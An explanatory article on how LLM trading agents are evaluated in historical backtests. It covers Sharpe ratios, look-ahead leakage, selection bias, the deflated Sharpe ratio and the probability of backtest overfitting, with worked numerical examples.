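# Lessons from backtest overfitting for evaluating AI agents in historical simulations

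## What does testing an AI agent on past data involve?

A backtest is a simulation of how an investment strategy would have performed over a past period. A researcher feeds a trading rule the prices of, say, 2022 one day at a time, records what it would have bought and sold, and adds up the gains and losses. *Can LLM-based Financial Investing Strategies Outperform the Market in Long Run?* (Li, Kim and colleagues, 2026) describes backtesting as the standard way to assess an investment strategy.

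Since about 2023, researchers have applied the method to agents built on large language models, the kind of AI system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. An agent is a program that sends a model a description of the current situation, turns the model's reply into an action, and repeats the process with the new situation. A trading agent asks the model what to buy and sell. *Agentic Trading* (Xia, You and colleagues, 2026), a survey of work up to September 2026, covers 185 studies on the subject. In 80 of them, a system issued actual trading decisions and the researchers scored the outcome in a backtest, another simulated market or a live market.

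### One simulated decision

Wang (2026) describes each step of such a test for a benchmark called rta-bench-1 in *LLM Trading Agents Earn Beta, Not Alpha*. One of the benchmark's three periods covers the 217 trading days from 2 January to 11 November 2026. The agent starts with an imaginary $100,000 and may hold shares in up to ten of 56 large American companies.

At the close of every fifth trading day, normally 16:00 in New York, the simulator assembles a prompt, the text that the model will read. The prompt covers the market as a whole (whether the main index is trending up or down, how nervous option prices suggest investors are), the agent's own portfolio (cash, positions, gains and losses so far) and the 56 stocks. For each stock it gives recent returns, a set of standard technical indicators and at most three headlines that their publishers released in the 72 hours before the close.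 A headline released at 16:05 can appear only in a later prompt, because an agent that saw it at 16:00 would be trading on future information. Any route by which later information reaches a simulated decision is called look-ahead leakage.

The model then replies with a list of orders in a fixed format that a program can read, such as to buy a stock up to a given share of the portfolio or to sell half of a holding. If the list is empty, the agent keeps its current holdings. If the program can't parse the reply, the agent also keeps its holdings, and the simulator records the failure.

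Next the simulator fills the orders at the following morning's opening price and deducts trading costs. Suppose the model orders $10,000 of a stock that closed at $100 and opens at $101. The simulator buys at $101, then charges 0.05% of the order plus a tenth of the 1% overnight rise, for a total of 0.15%, or $15. It adds a further charge that increases with the size of the order relative to the stock's usual trading volume, which is about a dollar for an order this small in a heavily traded company. These charges add up for an agent that trades often. Of the 80 systems in the survey by Xia and colleagues, only 47 came with an explicit account of transaction costs.

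The simulator then revalues the portfolio at each day's prices and credits interest on idle cash. After the fifth close, it sends the agent a new prompt that includes the results of its earlier decisions. A run through the 2026 period takes about 43 such rounds. It produces a series of daily portfolio values and a log of every order, and all the scores come from these.

In some other tests, the agent decides every day. FinMem, an agent from 2023, trades one company's stock at a time and can choose to buy, sell or hold.

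### Scoring the result

The plainest score is the return, the percentage by which the portfolio grew or shrank. It ignores how rough the ride was, so most studies also report the Sharpe ratio, which divides the average return above the risk-free rate by the volatility of the returns:

Sharpe ratio = (average return − risk-free rate) / volatility

The risk-free rate is what an investor could have earned without taking market risk, usually on short-term government debt such as Treasury bills. Volatility is the standard deviation of the returns, which measures how widely they scatter around their average. A portfolio that returns 12% a year with a volatility of 16%, while Treasury bills pay 4%, has a Sharpe ratio of (12 − 4) / 16 = 0.5. At half the volatility, its ratio would be 1.

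Backtests usually produce daily returns, and analysts convert the daily Sharpe ratio to a yearly figure. Over a year of 252 trading days, the average return grows 252-fold. If one day's return is unrelated to the next, volatility grows only by a factor of about 15.9, the square root of 252, so the yearly ratio is about 15.9 times the daily one. For example, an average daily return of 0.05% above the risk-free rate, with a daily volatility of 1%, gives a daily ratio of 0.05 and a yearly ratio of about 0.8.

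*FinMem* (Yu, Li and colleagues, 2023) treats a Sharpe ratio above 1 as favourable and one above 2 as excellent, and reports 2.68 for its agent on Tesla shares. *TradingAgents* (Xiao, Sun and colleagues, 2024) reports 8.21 for its agent on Apple shares over three months of trading. In a footnote, the researchers wrote that this was above the range they had expected. They checked the agent's decisions for calculation errors and attributed the figure to a period with few setbacks. Annualising the ratio can hide how short the test was, since the 8.21 is based on only about 60 daily returns.

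Neither the return nor the Sharpe ratio shows where a gain came from. A portfolio that holds shares rises when the market rises, whoever picked the shares. Analysts therefore split a return into exposure, the part that comes from holding the market or a known style of investment, and alpha, the part left over, which may reflect skill. The usual tool is a regression, a statistical fit of the portfolio's daily returns to those of the market and the styles. In its simplest form, with the market alone:

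portfolio return − risk-free rate = alpha + beta × (market return − risk-free rate) + noise

Beta measures how strongly the portfolio moves with the market. If Treasury bills pay 4% and the market returns 14%, a portfolio with a beta of 0.6 should earn 0.6 × 10 = 6 points more than Treasury bills, or 10% in all, from its market exposure alone. If it earns 11%, its alpha is one percentage point. Wang estimates four exposures at once: the market, small companies, growth companies and recent winners.

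The same arithmetic applies in a falling market. In 2022 the fund that tracks the S&P 500 index of large American companies lost 18.6%, and a portfolio split evenly between that fund and Treasury bills lost about half as much. An agent that held a lot of cash that year would have beaten the market without picking stocks well.

### Which data the agent has already used

Testing a strategy on the same data that shaped it overstates how well it will perform, because the strategy fits chance patterns in those data as well as lasting ones. Researchers therefore distinguish in-sample data, which they use to choose a strategy, from out-of-sample data, which play no part in the choice.

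FinMem's training period ran from August 2021 to early October 2022. For each day in that period, the agent saw whether the share price rose or fell the next day, and it stored what it inferred about the link between news and prices. From 6 October 2022 it had to trade without those answers. A later date is not enough to make a test period out-of-sample, however. Yu and colleagues ran the agent with three attitudes to risk and reported, for each stock, the one that earned most in the test period, which made that period in-sample for the choice of risk attitude.

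The word "training" has two meanings here. FinMem's training period filled the agent's memory with notes but did not change the underlying language model. The company that built the model had already trained it on a vast body of text. That text is said to contain nothing from after a certain date, called the training cutoff. A test on a period that begins after this date is a post-cutoff test.

The same backtest period can fall after one model's cutoff but before another's. Anthropic gives July 2025 as the cutoff for Claude Haiku 4.5, so all of Wang's 2026 period is new to that model. OpenAI gives February 2026 for GPT-5.6 Luna, which falls within the period, so Wang scores the part after the cutoff separately. The benchmark's other two periods, 2020 and 2022, are before the cutoff of every model in the study.

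A program generates its random choices from a starting number called the random seed, and the same seed gives the same choices. In Wang's benchmark, some runs hide each company behind an alias such as S01, and the seed determines which company gets which alias. A language model adds more randomness because it normally picks each word of its reply at random from a range of likely ones. As a result, two runs of the same agent over the same days can end with different portfolios. Some researchers therefore repeat the run. *FinCon* (2024), which presents an agent of the same name, reports the median of five repetitions.

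### Why researchers replay history

The alternative to a backtest is a live test, in which the agent decides before the outcome exists. This rules out look-ahead leakage, but learning how an agent fares over a year takes a year, and learning how it behaves in a crash means waiting for one. A backtest can run through a year of about 50 weekly decisions without waiting between them, and its designer can choose the market conditions. Wang's three periods, for example, are a rising market, a slow decline, and the crash and rebound of 2020.

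Backtests can also be repeated, which matters as much as their speed. LiveTradeBench, a live test that Wang discusses, lasted 50 trading days, and a model released afterwards can't be tested live on those days. In a backtest, researchers can test every model on the same days under the same rules. If they save a model's replies, others can recompute its score without paying to run the model.

Replay can be expensive, though. Xiao and colleagues say they limited their test to three months because each prediction took 11 calls to a language model and more than 20 to other tools. At one prediction a day, that is about 660 model calls for a single stock. Simpler agents need far fewer, and those in Wang's benchmark make one call per decision.

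Economists also replay history, giving a model the data available at some past date and asking it to forecast inflation or growth. *AI Agent Observability in Finance* (Ren, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes one such exercise, HindsightBench, which presents models with monthly snapshots of the economy and shows, hides or shifts the date. Statistical agencies often revise their figures long after first publishing them, so a faithful replay needs point-in-time data, meaning data as they stood at the simulated moment. In event forecasting, researchers ask a model about elections, wars or court rulings that have since been settled, and compare its stated probabilities with what happened. These replays need no simulated broker, but they also depend on keeping the answer from the model.

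### The published agents and their tests

Four trading agents appear often in this literature. FinMem gives a single model a layered memory, in which daily news fades quickly and annual reports persist. FinAgent, from *A Multimodal Foundation Agent for Financial Trading* (2024), adds price charts and conventional trading indicators to the model's input. The other two divide the work among several roles. In FinCon, a manager makes the decisions on the advice of specialised analysts. TradingAgents imitates a trading firm, with optimistic and pessimistic researchers who argue before a trader acts and a risk team that reviews the trade.

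| Agent | Original test period | Length | What it traded |
|---|---|---|---|
| FinMem | 6 October 2022 – 10 April 2023 | 6 months | 5 stocks |
| FinAgent | 1 June 2023 – 1 January 2024 | 7 months | 5 stocks and the cryptocurrency Ethereum |
| FinCon | 5 October 2022 – 10 June 2023 | 8 months | 8 stocks |
| TradingAgents | 1 January – 29 March 2024 | 3 months | 3 stocks |

The reported gains were large. FinMem made 62% on Tesla over six months in which holding the shares lost 19%, and TradingAgents made 27% on Apple while the shares fell by 5%. The tests also overlap a good deal. All four include Amazon, and the designers of FinMem and FinAgent picked companies partly because heavy press coverage gave the agents plenty to read. Among the nine systems that Li and colleagues list, MarketSenseAI 2.0 had the broadest test, which covered 100 stocks over two years.

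Three errors can inflate a backtest's score even when the simulator's arithmetic is right. First, the reported result may be the best of many trials, where a trial is any strategy, prompt, model or configuration whose performance someone looked at before choosing which one to report. Second, the model may have been trained on text about the test period, so it recalls what it is supposed to predict. Third, the simulation may leave out companies, funds or events that failed or faded, so the agent never faces some of the losses an investor could have suffered at the time. This third error is known as survivorship bias.

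## Why does choosing the best of many backtests give a false result?

A strategy without any skill can have a Sharpe ratio above or below zero in a backtest, purely by chance. A researcher who backtests ten such strategies will usually find a few that look profitable. If the researcher reports only the best one, readers may mistake its luck for skill.

### How good the luckiest trial looks

Luck affects the Sharpe ratio more in a short backtest. The average of T daily returns typically differs from the true average by the daily volatility divided by √T. The Sharpe ratio is the average return divided by that volatility, so the typical error in a daily Sharpe ratio, called the standard error, is about 1/√T. Annualising multiplies it by √252, which gives about 1 for one year of data and 0.45 for five years. A strategy with no skill therefore has roughly a one-in-six chance of showing an annualised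 Sharpe ratio above 1 in a one-year backtest.

Bailey, Borwein and colleagues (2014), in *Pseudo-Mathematics and Financial Charlatanism*, worked out what this does to the best of several trials. Suppose that N trials are independent of each other, that none has any skill, and that their Sharpe ratios follow a normal distribution around zero with standard deviation s. The best of them will then average about

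s × [(1 − g) × Z(1 − 1/N) + g × Z(1 − 1/(N × e))]

Z(p) is the value a standard normal variable falls below with probability p, e is about 2.718, and g, the Euler–Mascheroni constant, is about 0.577.

The formula starts from Z(1 − 1/N), the level that any one trial has a 1/N chance of beating, so on average one of N trials beats it. For 100 trials this level is 2.33. The best trial sometimes exceeds it by a lot but seldom falls far short, so the average best is a little higher. As N grows, the distribution of the best result approaches the Gumbel distribution, whose mean is its location plus g times its scale. *Predicting and Preventing Overfitting of Financial Models* (Chalana, 2017) sketches the proof. The location is Z(1 − 1/N), and the scale is the gap between the two Z terms, which is 0.35 for 100 trials. The best of 100 therefore averages 2.33 + 0.577 × 0.35 = 2.53 standard deviations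 above zero. In a simulation of 10,000 sets of 100 skill-less strategies, reported in the blog post *Deflated Sharpe Ratio* (2018), the average best was 2.50.

With s set to the standard error, the formula gives these annual Sharpe ratios for the best of N skill-less trials:

| Trials | Best after one year of data | Best after five years | Years of data at which the best averages 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
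| 10 | 1.57 | 0.70 | 2.5 |
| 45 | 2.24 | 1.00 | 5.0 |
| 100 | 2.53 | 1.13 | 6.4 |
| 1,000 | 3.26 | 1.46 | 10.6 |

The first few trials inflate the best result the most. In a one-year backtest, going from one skill-less trial to ten raises the expected best Sharpe ratio from 0 to 1.57, and the next 990 trials only about double it. Even a simple strategy can produce many trials. One with seven yes-or-no settings has 128 combinations, and the best of 128 skill-less trials averages about 2.6 over a year.

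The problem is worse for AI agents because many of their tests last less than a year. Over the six months of FinMem's test, the standard error of the Sharpe ratio is about 1.4, and the best of 20 trials with no skill would average about 2.7. Yu and colleagues reported 2.68 for Tesla, and their three attitudes to risk on five stocks already make 15 runs. Selection alone probably doesn't explain the ratio of 8.21 for TradingAgents on Apple, because over 60 days even the best of 1,000 trials with no skill would average only about 6.7.

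### How long a backtest must be

The last column of the table is what Bailey and colleagues call the minimum backtest length. To calculate it, they set the expected best equal to some Sharpe ratio and solve for the number of years:

minimum length in years ≈ ([(1 − g) × Z(1 − 1/N) + g × Z(1 − 1/(N × e))] / Sharpe ratio)²

With five years of data, a researcher can try about 45 independent configurations before luck alone should produce a Sharpe ratio of 1. With two years, the limit is seven. As a rough upper bound, the minimum backtest length in years is always less than 2 × ln(N) divided by the square of the Sharpe ratio, where N is the number of independent configurations tried. Bailey and colleagues describe the minimum as a necessary condition, since a researcher can still overfit a longer backtest. They also conclude that readers cannot assess the risk of overfitting if a backtest is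 published without its number of trials.

The formula assumes that the trials are independent. A rule that compares the average price of the last 50 days with that of the last 200 makes nearly the same trades as one that uses 51 and 200, so the two hardly count as two trials. In one demonstration, Bailey and colleagues generated 1,000 days of random prices and searched 8,800 versions of a monthly trading rule, varying the day of entry, the holding period, the loss at which to sell, and whether to bet on a rise or a fall. The best version had a Sharpe ratio of 1.27, and by a standard test that did not account for the search, the chance that its true ratio was below zero was under 1%. The formula would give about 1.9 for 8,800 independent trials, but the search reached less than that because many of the versions overlapped. A raw count of trials therefore overstates the effect of luck when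 the trials resemble each other, and Bailey and colleagues suggest estimating the number of independent trials with a technique such as principal component analysis.

### Testing a Sharpe ratio against luck

Two measures turn this arithmetic into a test. Bailey and López de Prado, in *The Sharpe ratio efficient frontier*, introduced the Probabilistic Sharpe Ratio (PSR), which expresses how confidently a result beats a chosen benchmark:

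PSR = Φ( (SR − SR\*) × √(T − 1) / √(1 − skewness × SR + (kurtosis − 1)/4 × SR²) )

SR is the observed Sharpe ratio, SR\* is the benchmark, and T is the number of returns. If the returns are daily, both ratios must be daily too, not annual. Φ uses the normal distribution to convert the result into a probability.

The numerator grows with the distance from the benchmark and with the length of the test. The denominator adjusts for the shape of the returns. Skewness measures how lopsided the returns are and is negative for a strategy that usually makes small gains and occasionally takes a large loss. Kurtosis measures how often extreme returns occur and equals 3 for a normal distribution. For a strategy with a positive Sharpe ratio, negative skewness and high kurtosis increase the denominator and lower the confidence, because a short record may not include the rare large losses.

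The Deflated Sharpe Ratio (DSR) (Bailey and López de Prado, 2014) is the same calculation with a higher benchmark. It replaces SR\* with the highest Sharpe ratio expected from N trials with no skill, where s is usually taken from the spread of the trials' actual Sharpe ratios.

In the 2018 blog post's example, a researcher tries 100 strategies, whose annual Sharpe ratios have a variance of 0.5, and picks one with a ratio of 2.5 over 1,250 days. Its returns have a skewness of −3 and a kurtosis of 10.

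- The standard deviation s is √0.5, or 0.71, so the threshold is 0.71 × 2.53 = 1.79 a year. Divided by √252, that is 0.113 a day.
- The observed ratio of 2.5 a year is 0.157 a day, which is 0.045 above the threshold. Multiplied by √1,249, this gives 1.58.
- The denominator is √(1 + 3 × 0.157 + 2.25 × 0.157²), or 1.24.
- The DSR is Φ(1.58 / 1.24) = Φ(1.28), or 0.90.

The same strategy would score above 0.9999 against a benchmark of zero, but after deflation it scores 0.90, below the usual 95% standard. The 0.90 means that a strategy whose true Sharpe ratio equalled the threshold would score this well or better about 10% of the time. The blog post interprets it too loosely, as a 90% chance that the strategy's true ratio is positive. The chance that the strategy is good also depends on how common good strategies are among those people try. ADIA Lab's *How to Use the Sharpe Ratio*, a summary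 of a paper by López de Prado, Lipton and Zoonekynd, lists this misinterpretation among five common errors in using the ratio.

The choice of s can change whether a strategy passes. The example uses 0.71, but the standard error for 1,250 days is about 0.45. Using 0.45 would lower the threshold to about 1.14 and raise the DSR to 0.99, a comfortable pass. A spread wider than chance would produce suggests that the strategies differ in quality, but the DSR's usual threshold is calculated as if all of it were luck.

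*Thinking Fast, Trading Late* (2026) uses the theoretical standard error because most of its recorded trials measured something other than a Sharpe ratio. With 545 trials and only 139 test days, its threshold is a daily Sharpe ratio of 0.26, or about 4.1 annualized, and none of its portfolios came close to that.

The formula gives no usable benchmark at N = 1, because Z(1 − 1/N) becomes Z(0), which is minus infinity. By convention, analysts then use a benchmark of zero, which turns the DSR back into the PSR. This gives researchers a reason to commit to one strategy before testing it. *What survives honest evaluation?* (Gencay, 2026) points out that a hypothesis registered in advance faces almost no deflation, while the winner of a broad search must beat a high benchmark. The lower benchmark is fair only if the researcher ran no earlier trials.

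The DSR says whether to believe in a winner but doesn't estimate how good it is. Pav (2026), in *Post-Selection Estimation of Sharpe Ratios*, compared ways to make that estimate in simulations with 10, 100 or 1,000 strategies and two to eight years of daily returns. One option is to subtract the expected best of N from the winner's ratio. Another, the James–Stein estimator, pulls the winner towards the average of all trials, and pulls harder when chance alone could account for most of their spread:

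estimate = average + k × (winner − average), where k ≈ 1 − (variance due to chance / observed variance)

In the blog post's example, chance accounts for about 0.2 of the total variance of 0.5, so k is about 0.6. If the 100 trials averaged zero, the best guess for the winner's true Sharpe ratio would be about 1.5 instead of 2.5. Pav found that the James–Stein method had the smallest errors when the strategies' true ratios followed a normal distribution, while subtracting the expected best gave estimates that were too low. Subtraction did somewhat better when every strategy was either good or bad by the same amount. The James–Stein method needs the result of every trial, so a researcher who keeps only the winner's result and the number of trials can't use it.

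### Why a hold-out period is not enough

Many researchers guard against overfitting with a hold-out, which is out-of-sample data they set aside to test the chosen strategy. This works if they test a single strategy once, because the result is then noisy but not inflated. *Backtest overfitting in financial markets* (Bailey, Borwein and colleagues, 2016) gives an example with random prices. The paper's program searched the first half of the series for the best seasonal trading rule and found one with a Sharpe ratio of 1.59. On the second half, the same rule scored −0.18.

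A hold-out gives less protection as soon as the researcher reuses it. If a researcher tests 20 strategies with no skill on a one-year hold-out and reports the best, its Sharpe ratio will average about 1.9, the same as without a hold-out. Testing them one at a time doesn't help, because a researcher who sees a poor result, adjusts the strategy and tests it again has used the hold-out to choose, which makes it in-sample. At 95% confidence, a worthless strategy passes about one time in 20, so, according to Mathematical Investor's *FAQs on backtest overfitting*, 20 attempts should be enough to get one through.

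*VST* (2026), a paper on AI agents that search for trading signals, reports a median Sharpe ratio of 0.71 for 20 portfolios chosen from 852. It cautions that its hold-out guards against look-ahead but not against inflation from selection.

Bailey, Borwein and colleagues (2014) argue in *The Probability of Backtest Overfitting* that a hold-out can't correctly assess a backtest, because it ignores how many strategies the researcher tried beforehand. That seems too strong if nobody has used the hold-out data before. But their other objections explain why unused hold-outs are rare. When the data are public, the researcher has probably already used them. Even a careful researcher remembers roughly what markets did. Anyone designing a strategy in 2024 knew that technology shares had fallen in 2022, and could hardly avoid letting that influence the design.

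A hold-out also uses up data. Bailey and colleagues cite advice against using one when the sample has fewer than 1,000 observations, which is about 20 years of data for a strategy that trades weekly. If the hold-out comes from the end of the sample, the researcher has to design the strategy without the most recent and often most relevant data. Bailey and colleagues propose an alternative, the probability of backtest overfitting, which avoids a fixed hold-out by splitting the data in many ways.

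Researchers can get an untouched hold-out by waiting for new data. Leinweber and Sisk presented a strategy at a conference and announced that they would publish its results on new data six months later. Bailey and colleagues praise this as a rare exception in finance. However, six months is a short record, and an annualized Sharpe ratio estimated from it has a standard error of about 1.4.

### What happened to strategies that people built

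Investment banks sell "alternative beta" products, which follow fixed rules to earn the return on a known investment style, such as buying cheap shares or recent winners. The banks usually advertise these products with a backtest. In *Quantifying Backtest Overfitting in Alternative Beta Strategies* (2017), Suhonen, Lennkh and Perez compared the backtested and live results of 215 products, with an average of 10.7 years of backtest and 4.6 years of live returns.

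LeCompte's *Live Performance of Alternative Beta Products* reports that the median Sharpe ratio of 215 products fell by about three-quarters, from 1.20 in backtests to 0.31 live. Only 18 products did at least as well live as in their backtest, and 65 had a negative live ratio. The most complex strategies lost about 30 percentage points more of their Sharpe ratio than the simplest. This is consistent with overfitting, since a complex strategy has more settings to adjust.

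The 2008 financial crisis doesn't explain the result, because the median fall was still 62% when Suhonen and his co-authors compared only the three years before and after each launch (Mathematical Investor, *Backtest overfitting in smart beta investments*, 2017). But overfitting may not be the whole cause. LeCompte notes that markets may have adapted to the strategies. Banks may also tend to launch a product after its style has had a few good years, which would improve the backtested results even if nobody had tuned the rules. The products did have some value as a group. If their true Sharpe ratios had all been zero, about half should have had a negative live ratio, but fewer than a third did.

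Another study, *All That Glitters Is Not Gold* (Wiecki, Campbell and colleagues, 2016), examined 888 algorithms from Quantopian, a website where people could write and backtest trading algorithms. Each had at least six months of data from after its author had finished it. Differences in the backtest Sharpe ratio explained less than 2.5% of the differences in later performance. Noise accounts for some of this, because six months is too short to measure a Sharpe ratio well, so even a perfect measure of skill would have predicted the results poorly. The study's other main finding was that the more backtests an author had run on an algorithm, the further its later performance fell short of its backtest. Selection would produce this pattern, which is harder to explain by noise.

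Overfitting might also make a strategy likely to lose money, rather than just leave it with no skill. In simulations with trendless random series, Bailey and colleagues found that the strategy that did best in the first half of the data earned nothing on average in the second. When they forced every series to have the same average over the whole period, the best strategies from the first half went on to lose, because a series that is above its average in the first half must be below it in the second. Bailey and colleagues argue that crowded trades and market reversals have a similar effect in practice. The bank products show little sign of this effect, since their median was positive.

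### Do published predictors of returns hold up?

Academic finance also has a selection problem. Researchers have published hundreds of characteristics that supposedly predict which shares will do well, such as a low price relative to earnings. They usually judge a predictor by its t-ratio, the average return divided by its standard error, and treat a value above about 2 as significant. For a trading strategy, the t-ratio is roughly the annual Sharpe ratio times the square root of the number of years.

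In *Backtesting*, Harvey and Liu argue that this standard suits a single test. Someone who tries 100 irrelevant variables should expect about five to pass it by chance, so they would make the standard stricter as the number of tests grows. They also reject the investment industry's practice of halving every backtested Sharpe ratio, because a marginal result should be cut by much more than a very strong one. Harvey, Liu and Zhu had earlier concluded that most claimed findings in this field are likely false.

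Other researchers disagree. Chen and Zimmermann (2022), in *Open Source Cross-Sectional Asset Pricing*, rebuilt the published predictors and released the code. Of the 161 predictors that were clearly significant in the original papers, 98% again had a t-ratio above 1.96. Jensen, Kelly and Pedersen (2023), in *Is There a Replication Crisis in Finance?*, studied 153 predictors in 93 countries and found that most replicate, including in data the original researchers had not used.

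Researchers disagree partly about what a large number of trials implies. The usual corrections count each extra predictor as another chance to get lucky. Jensen and colleagues instead estimate all the predictors together and sort them into 13 themes, so that similar results from related predictors count as evidence for each of them. In their model, the large number of predictors strengthens the evidence. The reasoning resembles that of the James–Stein estimator, in that if the results are better or more varied than luck would produce, some of them must be real.

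The international evidence is the stronger of the two replies. Chen and Zimmermann's result shows that the original calculations were sound, but repeating a calculation on the same data can't rule out luck. Data from other countries provide a better check, although stock markets in different countries often move together. Both replies concern predictors with decades of returns across thousands of companies, so they offer little reassurance about an agent that traded five stocks for six months.

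## How is the probability of backtest overfitting calculated, and what does it miss?

The probability of backtest overfitting (PBO) is the chance that the strategy with the best in-sample result ranks below the median of all strategies tried when tested out of sample. A strategy picked at random would rank below the median about half the time, so a PBO near 0.5 means that choosing by backtest works no better than choosing at random. If the PBO is near 0, the best in-sample strategy nearly always ranks in the upper half out of sample.

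Bailey and colleagues proposed the probability of backtest overfitting (PBO) to evaluate the process of selecting a strategy, not any single strategy. In their definition, a selection process overfits if the strategies it picks have an expected out-of-sample rank below the median. The definition uses only ranks, so a strategy can be a formula, a decision tree or a language model, and the researcher can rank by the Sharpe ratio or any other score. The Deflated Sharpe Ratio (DSR), by contrast, tests whether luck could explain the winning strategy's Sharpe ratio. *Backtesting Trading Strategies with GAN To Avoid Overfitting* (2022) notes that PBO applies only when someone chooses one strategy among several.

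### From a table of returns to a probability

Bailey and colleagues estimate PBO with a procedure they call combinatorially symmetric cross-validation (CSCV):

1. Put the returns of all N trials in a matrix, with one column per trial and one row per day, T rows in all. Each row must refer to the same date in every column.
2. Cut the rows into S consecutive blocks of equal length, where S is an even number.
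3. Take half of the blocks as in-sample data and the other half as out-of-sample data. Do this in every possible way.
4. For each split, find the trial with the best in-sample performance. Rank its out-of-sample performance among all N trials, from 1 for the worst to N for the best.
5. Divide that rank by N + 1 to get the relative rank ω, and convert it to a logit, λ = ln(ω / (1 − ω)). The logit is zero at the median, positive above it and negative below.
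6. PBO is the share of splits in which λ is zero or negative.

Taking the logit of ω doesn't change the PBO, since the logit's sign depends only on whether ω is above one half. The logit is useful for plotting, because a consistent selection process gives a cluster of similar positive logits.

Suppose that three strategies earned these returns, in per cent, over four blocks:

| Strategy | A | B | C | D | Whole period |
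|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 6 | −2 | −1 | 1 | 4 |
| Y | 2 | 3 | 2 | 3 | 10 |
| Z | −1 | 1 | 3 | 0 | 3 |

Four blocks split into halves in six ways. If performance is simply the sum of the returns, the splits come out as follows:

| In-sample | Winner | Out-of-sample | Returns of X, Y, Z there | Winner's rank | ω | λ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, B | Y | C, D | 0, 5, 3 | 3 | 0.75 | 1.10 |
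| C, D | Y | A, B | 4, 5, 0 | 3 | 0.75 | 1.10 |
| A, C | X | B, D | −1, 6, 1 | 1 | 0.25 | −1.10 |
| B, D | Y | A, C | 5, 4, 2 | 2 | 0.50 | 0 |
| A, D | X | B, C | −3, 5, 4 | 1 | 0.25 | −1.10 |
| B, C | Y | A, D | 7, 5, −1 | 2 | 0.50 | 0 |

Four of the six logits are zero or negative, so the PBO is 0.67. This high value reflects how easily X's one good block can mislead someone who sees only half of the data. It does not measure the quality of strategy Y, which did best over the whole period and never came last.

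The example also shows why a handful of trials is too few. Y finished exactly at the median in two of the splits, and not counting those would halve the PBO to 0.33. With 100 trials, a single rank hardly matters. Bailey and colleagues advise using many more than ten trials if it matters whether the PBO is below 0.1.

They recommend 16 blocks in most cases, which gives 12,870 splits (their 2014 manuscript misprints this as 12,780). With four years of daily data, each block lasts three months. Using 12 blocks gives only 924 splits, while using many more than 16 makes each block too short to keep seasonal patterns intact.

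The large number of splits makes the estimate look more precise than it is, because every split recombines the same market history. Bailey and colleagues used a formula for independent observations to put the error for 16 blocks below one percentage point at 95% confidence. Koshiyama and Firoozye (2019), in *Avoiding Backtesting Overfitting by Covariance-Penalties*, object that the same blocks recur in many splits, so the out-of-sample results are highly correlated.

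Koshiyama and Firoozye also dispute the claim that CSCV preserves the order of events. Each half keeps its blocks in sequence, but many splits join blocks that were months apart, and some use later data to choose a strategy and earlier data to test it. This matters little for a Sharpe ratio if daily returns are nearly unrelated to each other, but more for a score such as the largest fall from a peak, which depends on the order of gains and losses.

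### Tests with a known answer

Bailey and colleagues tried CSCV on their monthly calendar rule, using random prices. The best of 8,800 versions of the rule had a Sharpe ratio of 1.27. CSCV gave a PBO of 55%, and in about 53% of the splits the in-sample winner had a negative Sharpe ratio out of sample.

They then added a real effect to a second random series by raising the average return on the first five days of each month to a quarter of a standard deviation. The search found the effect, and its best rule bought on the first business day and held for four days. This rule's Sharpe ratio was 1.54, not much above the worthless rule's 1.27, but the PBO was only 13%. A reader could not have told from the two Sharpe ratios alone which rule had found a real effect.

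Even so, 13% is above the 5% cut-off that Bailey and colleagues describe as customary. Anyone who applied it strictly would have rejected a rule based on a genuine effect.

In another set of tests, they simulated many trials with a Sharpe ratio of exactly zero and one trial with a Sharpe ratio of 0, 1 or 2. The PBO behaved as follows:

| Sharpe ratio of the one different trial | 100 trials, 1,000 days | 200 trials, 1,000 days | 100 trials, 2,000 days |
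|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | near 1 | near 1 | near 1 |
| 1 | 0.7–0.8 | 0.75–0.85 | 0.4–0.5 |
| 2 | 0.1–0.2 | 0.2–0.3 | 0–0.04 |

The estimated probability of overfitting falls, as it should, when there are more data, which make the one good trial easier to find, and rises when there are more worthless trials, which make it harder to find.

### Why worthless strategies can give a PBO of one half or one

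The PBO is near 1 in the first row of the table but 55% for the calendar rule, which looks odd because the strategies in both cases have no skill.

The difference arises because Bailey and colleagues drew random returns for each simulated trial, then shifted and rescaled them so that the Sharpe ratio over the whole period was exactly zero. A trial recentred this way must lose in one half of the data whatever it gained in the other, so the trial that does best in-sample does worst out-of-sample in nearly every split. The guide to a software package for this calculation, *Probability of Backtest Overfitting*, does the same with 100 recentred random series and gets a PBO of exactly 1.

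Plain noise has no such constraint, so a strategy's luck in one half of the data is independent of its luck in the other, and the in-sample winner is equally likely to take any rank in the other half. The PBO then averages 50%, though it can be well above or below that for a single matrix. The calendar rule's PBO of 55% is what one would expect from noise.

Recentring also inflates the 0.7–0.8 in the second row of the table, because whenever the search picks one of the 99 worthless trials, that trial is bound to do badly out-of-sample. If the trials were noise that hadn't been recentred, the worthless trial it picked would beat the median half the time, and the PBO would be about 0.45, based on a rough calculation with normal distributions.

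Bailey and colleagues also checked CSCV's accuracy against a formula for the distribution of the best of many trials. The average error was 2.1 percentage points and the largest was 9.9, and most of the errors overstated the PBO. But the formula assumes the same recentring, so the agreement doesn't show that CSCV is accurate for trials whose averages vary freely.

The same arithmetic affects a chart often shown with the PBO, which plots the winner's out-of-sample Sharpe ratio against its in-sample one. The fitted line usually slopes downwards, and Bailey and colleagues take this as a sign that overfitting hurts future performance. But if the same strategy wins every split, its two halves always add up to the same total, so a better in-sample half means a worse out-of-sample half, and the line slopes downwards even if the strategy has real skill.

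Witzany (2021), in *A Bayesian Approach to Measurement of Backtest Overfitting*, demonstrated the problem using 200 actual trading rules. Witzany ran them on 1,000 days of the S&P 500 index, from June 2009 to May 2013, then changed their average returns and recalculated the PBO. One of the alternative methods, described below, assumes that some of the rules have no skill.

| Returns used | PBO from CSCV | PBO from Witzany's alternative |
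|---|---|---|
| As observed | 0.32 | 0.40 |
| All averages moved close to zero | 1.00 | 0.45 |
| Best rule's return raised by 19 points a year | 0.01 | 0.06 |

The second row shows the recentring effect again. In the third row, one rule has a Sharpe ratio of 2.27, far above the rest, and CSCV's estimate that it will lose only about 3% of its Sharpe ratio out-of-sample seems too optimistic. The estimate is low because a strategy's out-of-sample return, averaged over all splits, equals its return over the whole period. If one strategy is the best in almost every split, CSCV shows almost no decline, even if that strategy was lucky for the entire four years.

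### Limits that the authors state

Bailey and colleagues list several ways a PBO can mislead, some of which depend on the researcher's honesty. The matrix must contain every trial. They compare leaving some out to removing patients from a drug trial after the drug has failed them, and warn that hiding trials leads to an underestimate. In their simulations, the PBO rose when the number of trials doubled. But hiding trials can also raise the PBO, because deleting only the worst ones raises the median that the winner has to beat.

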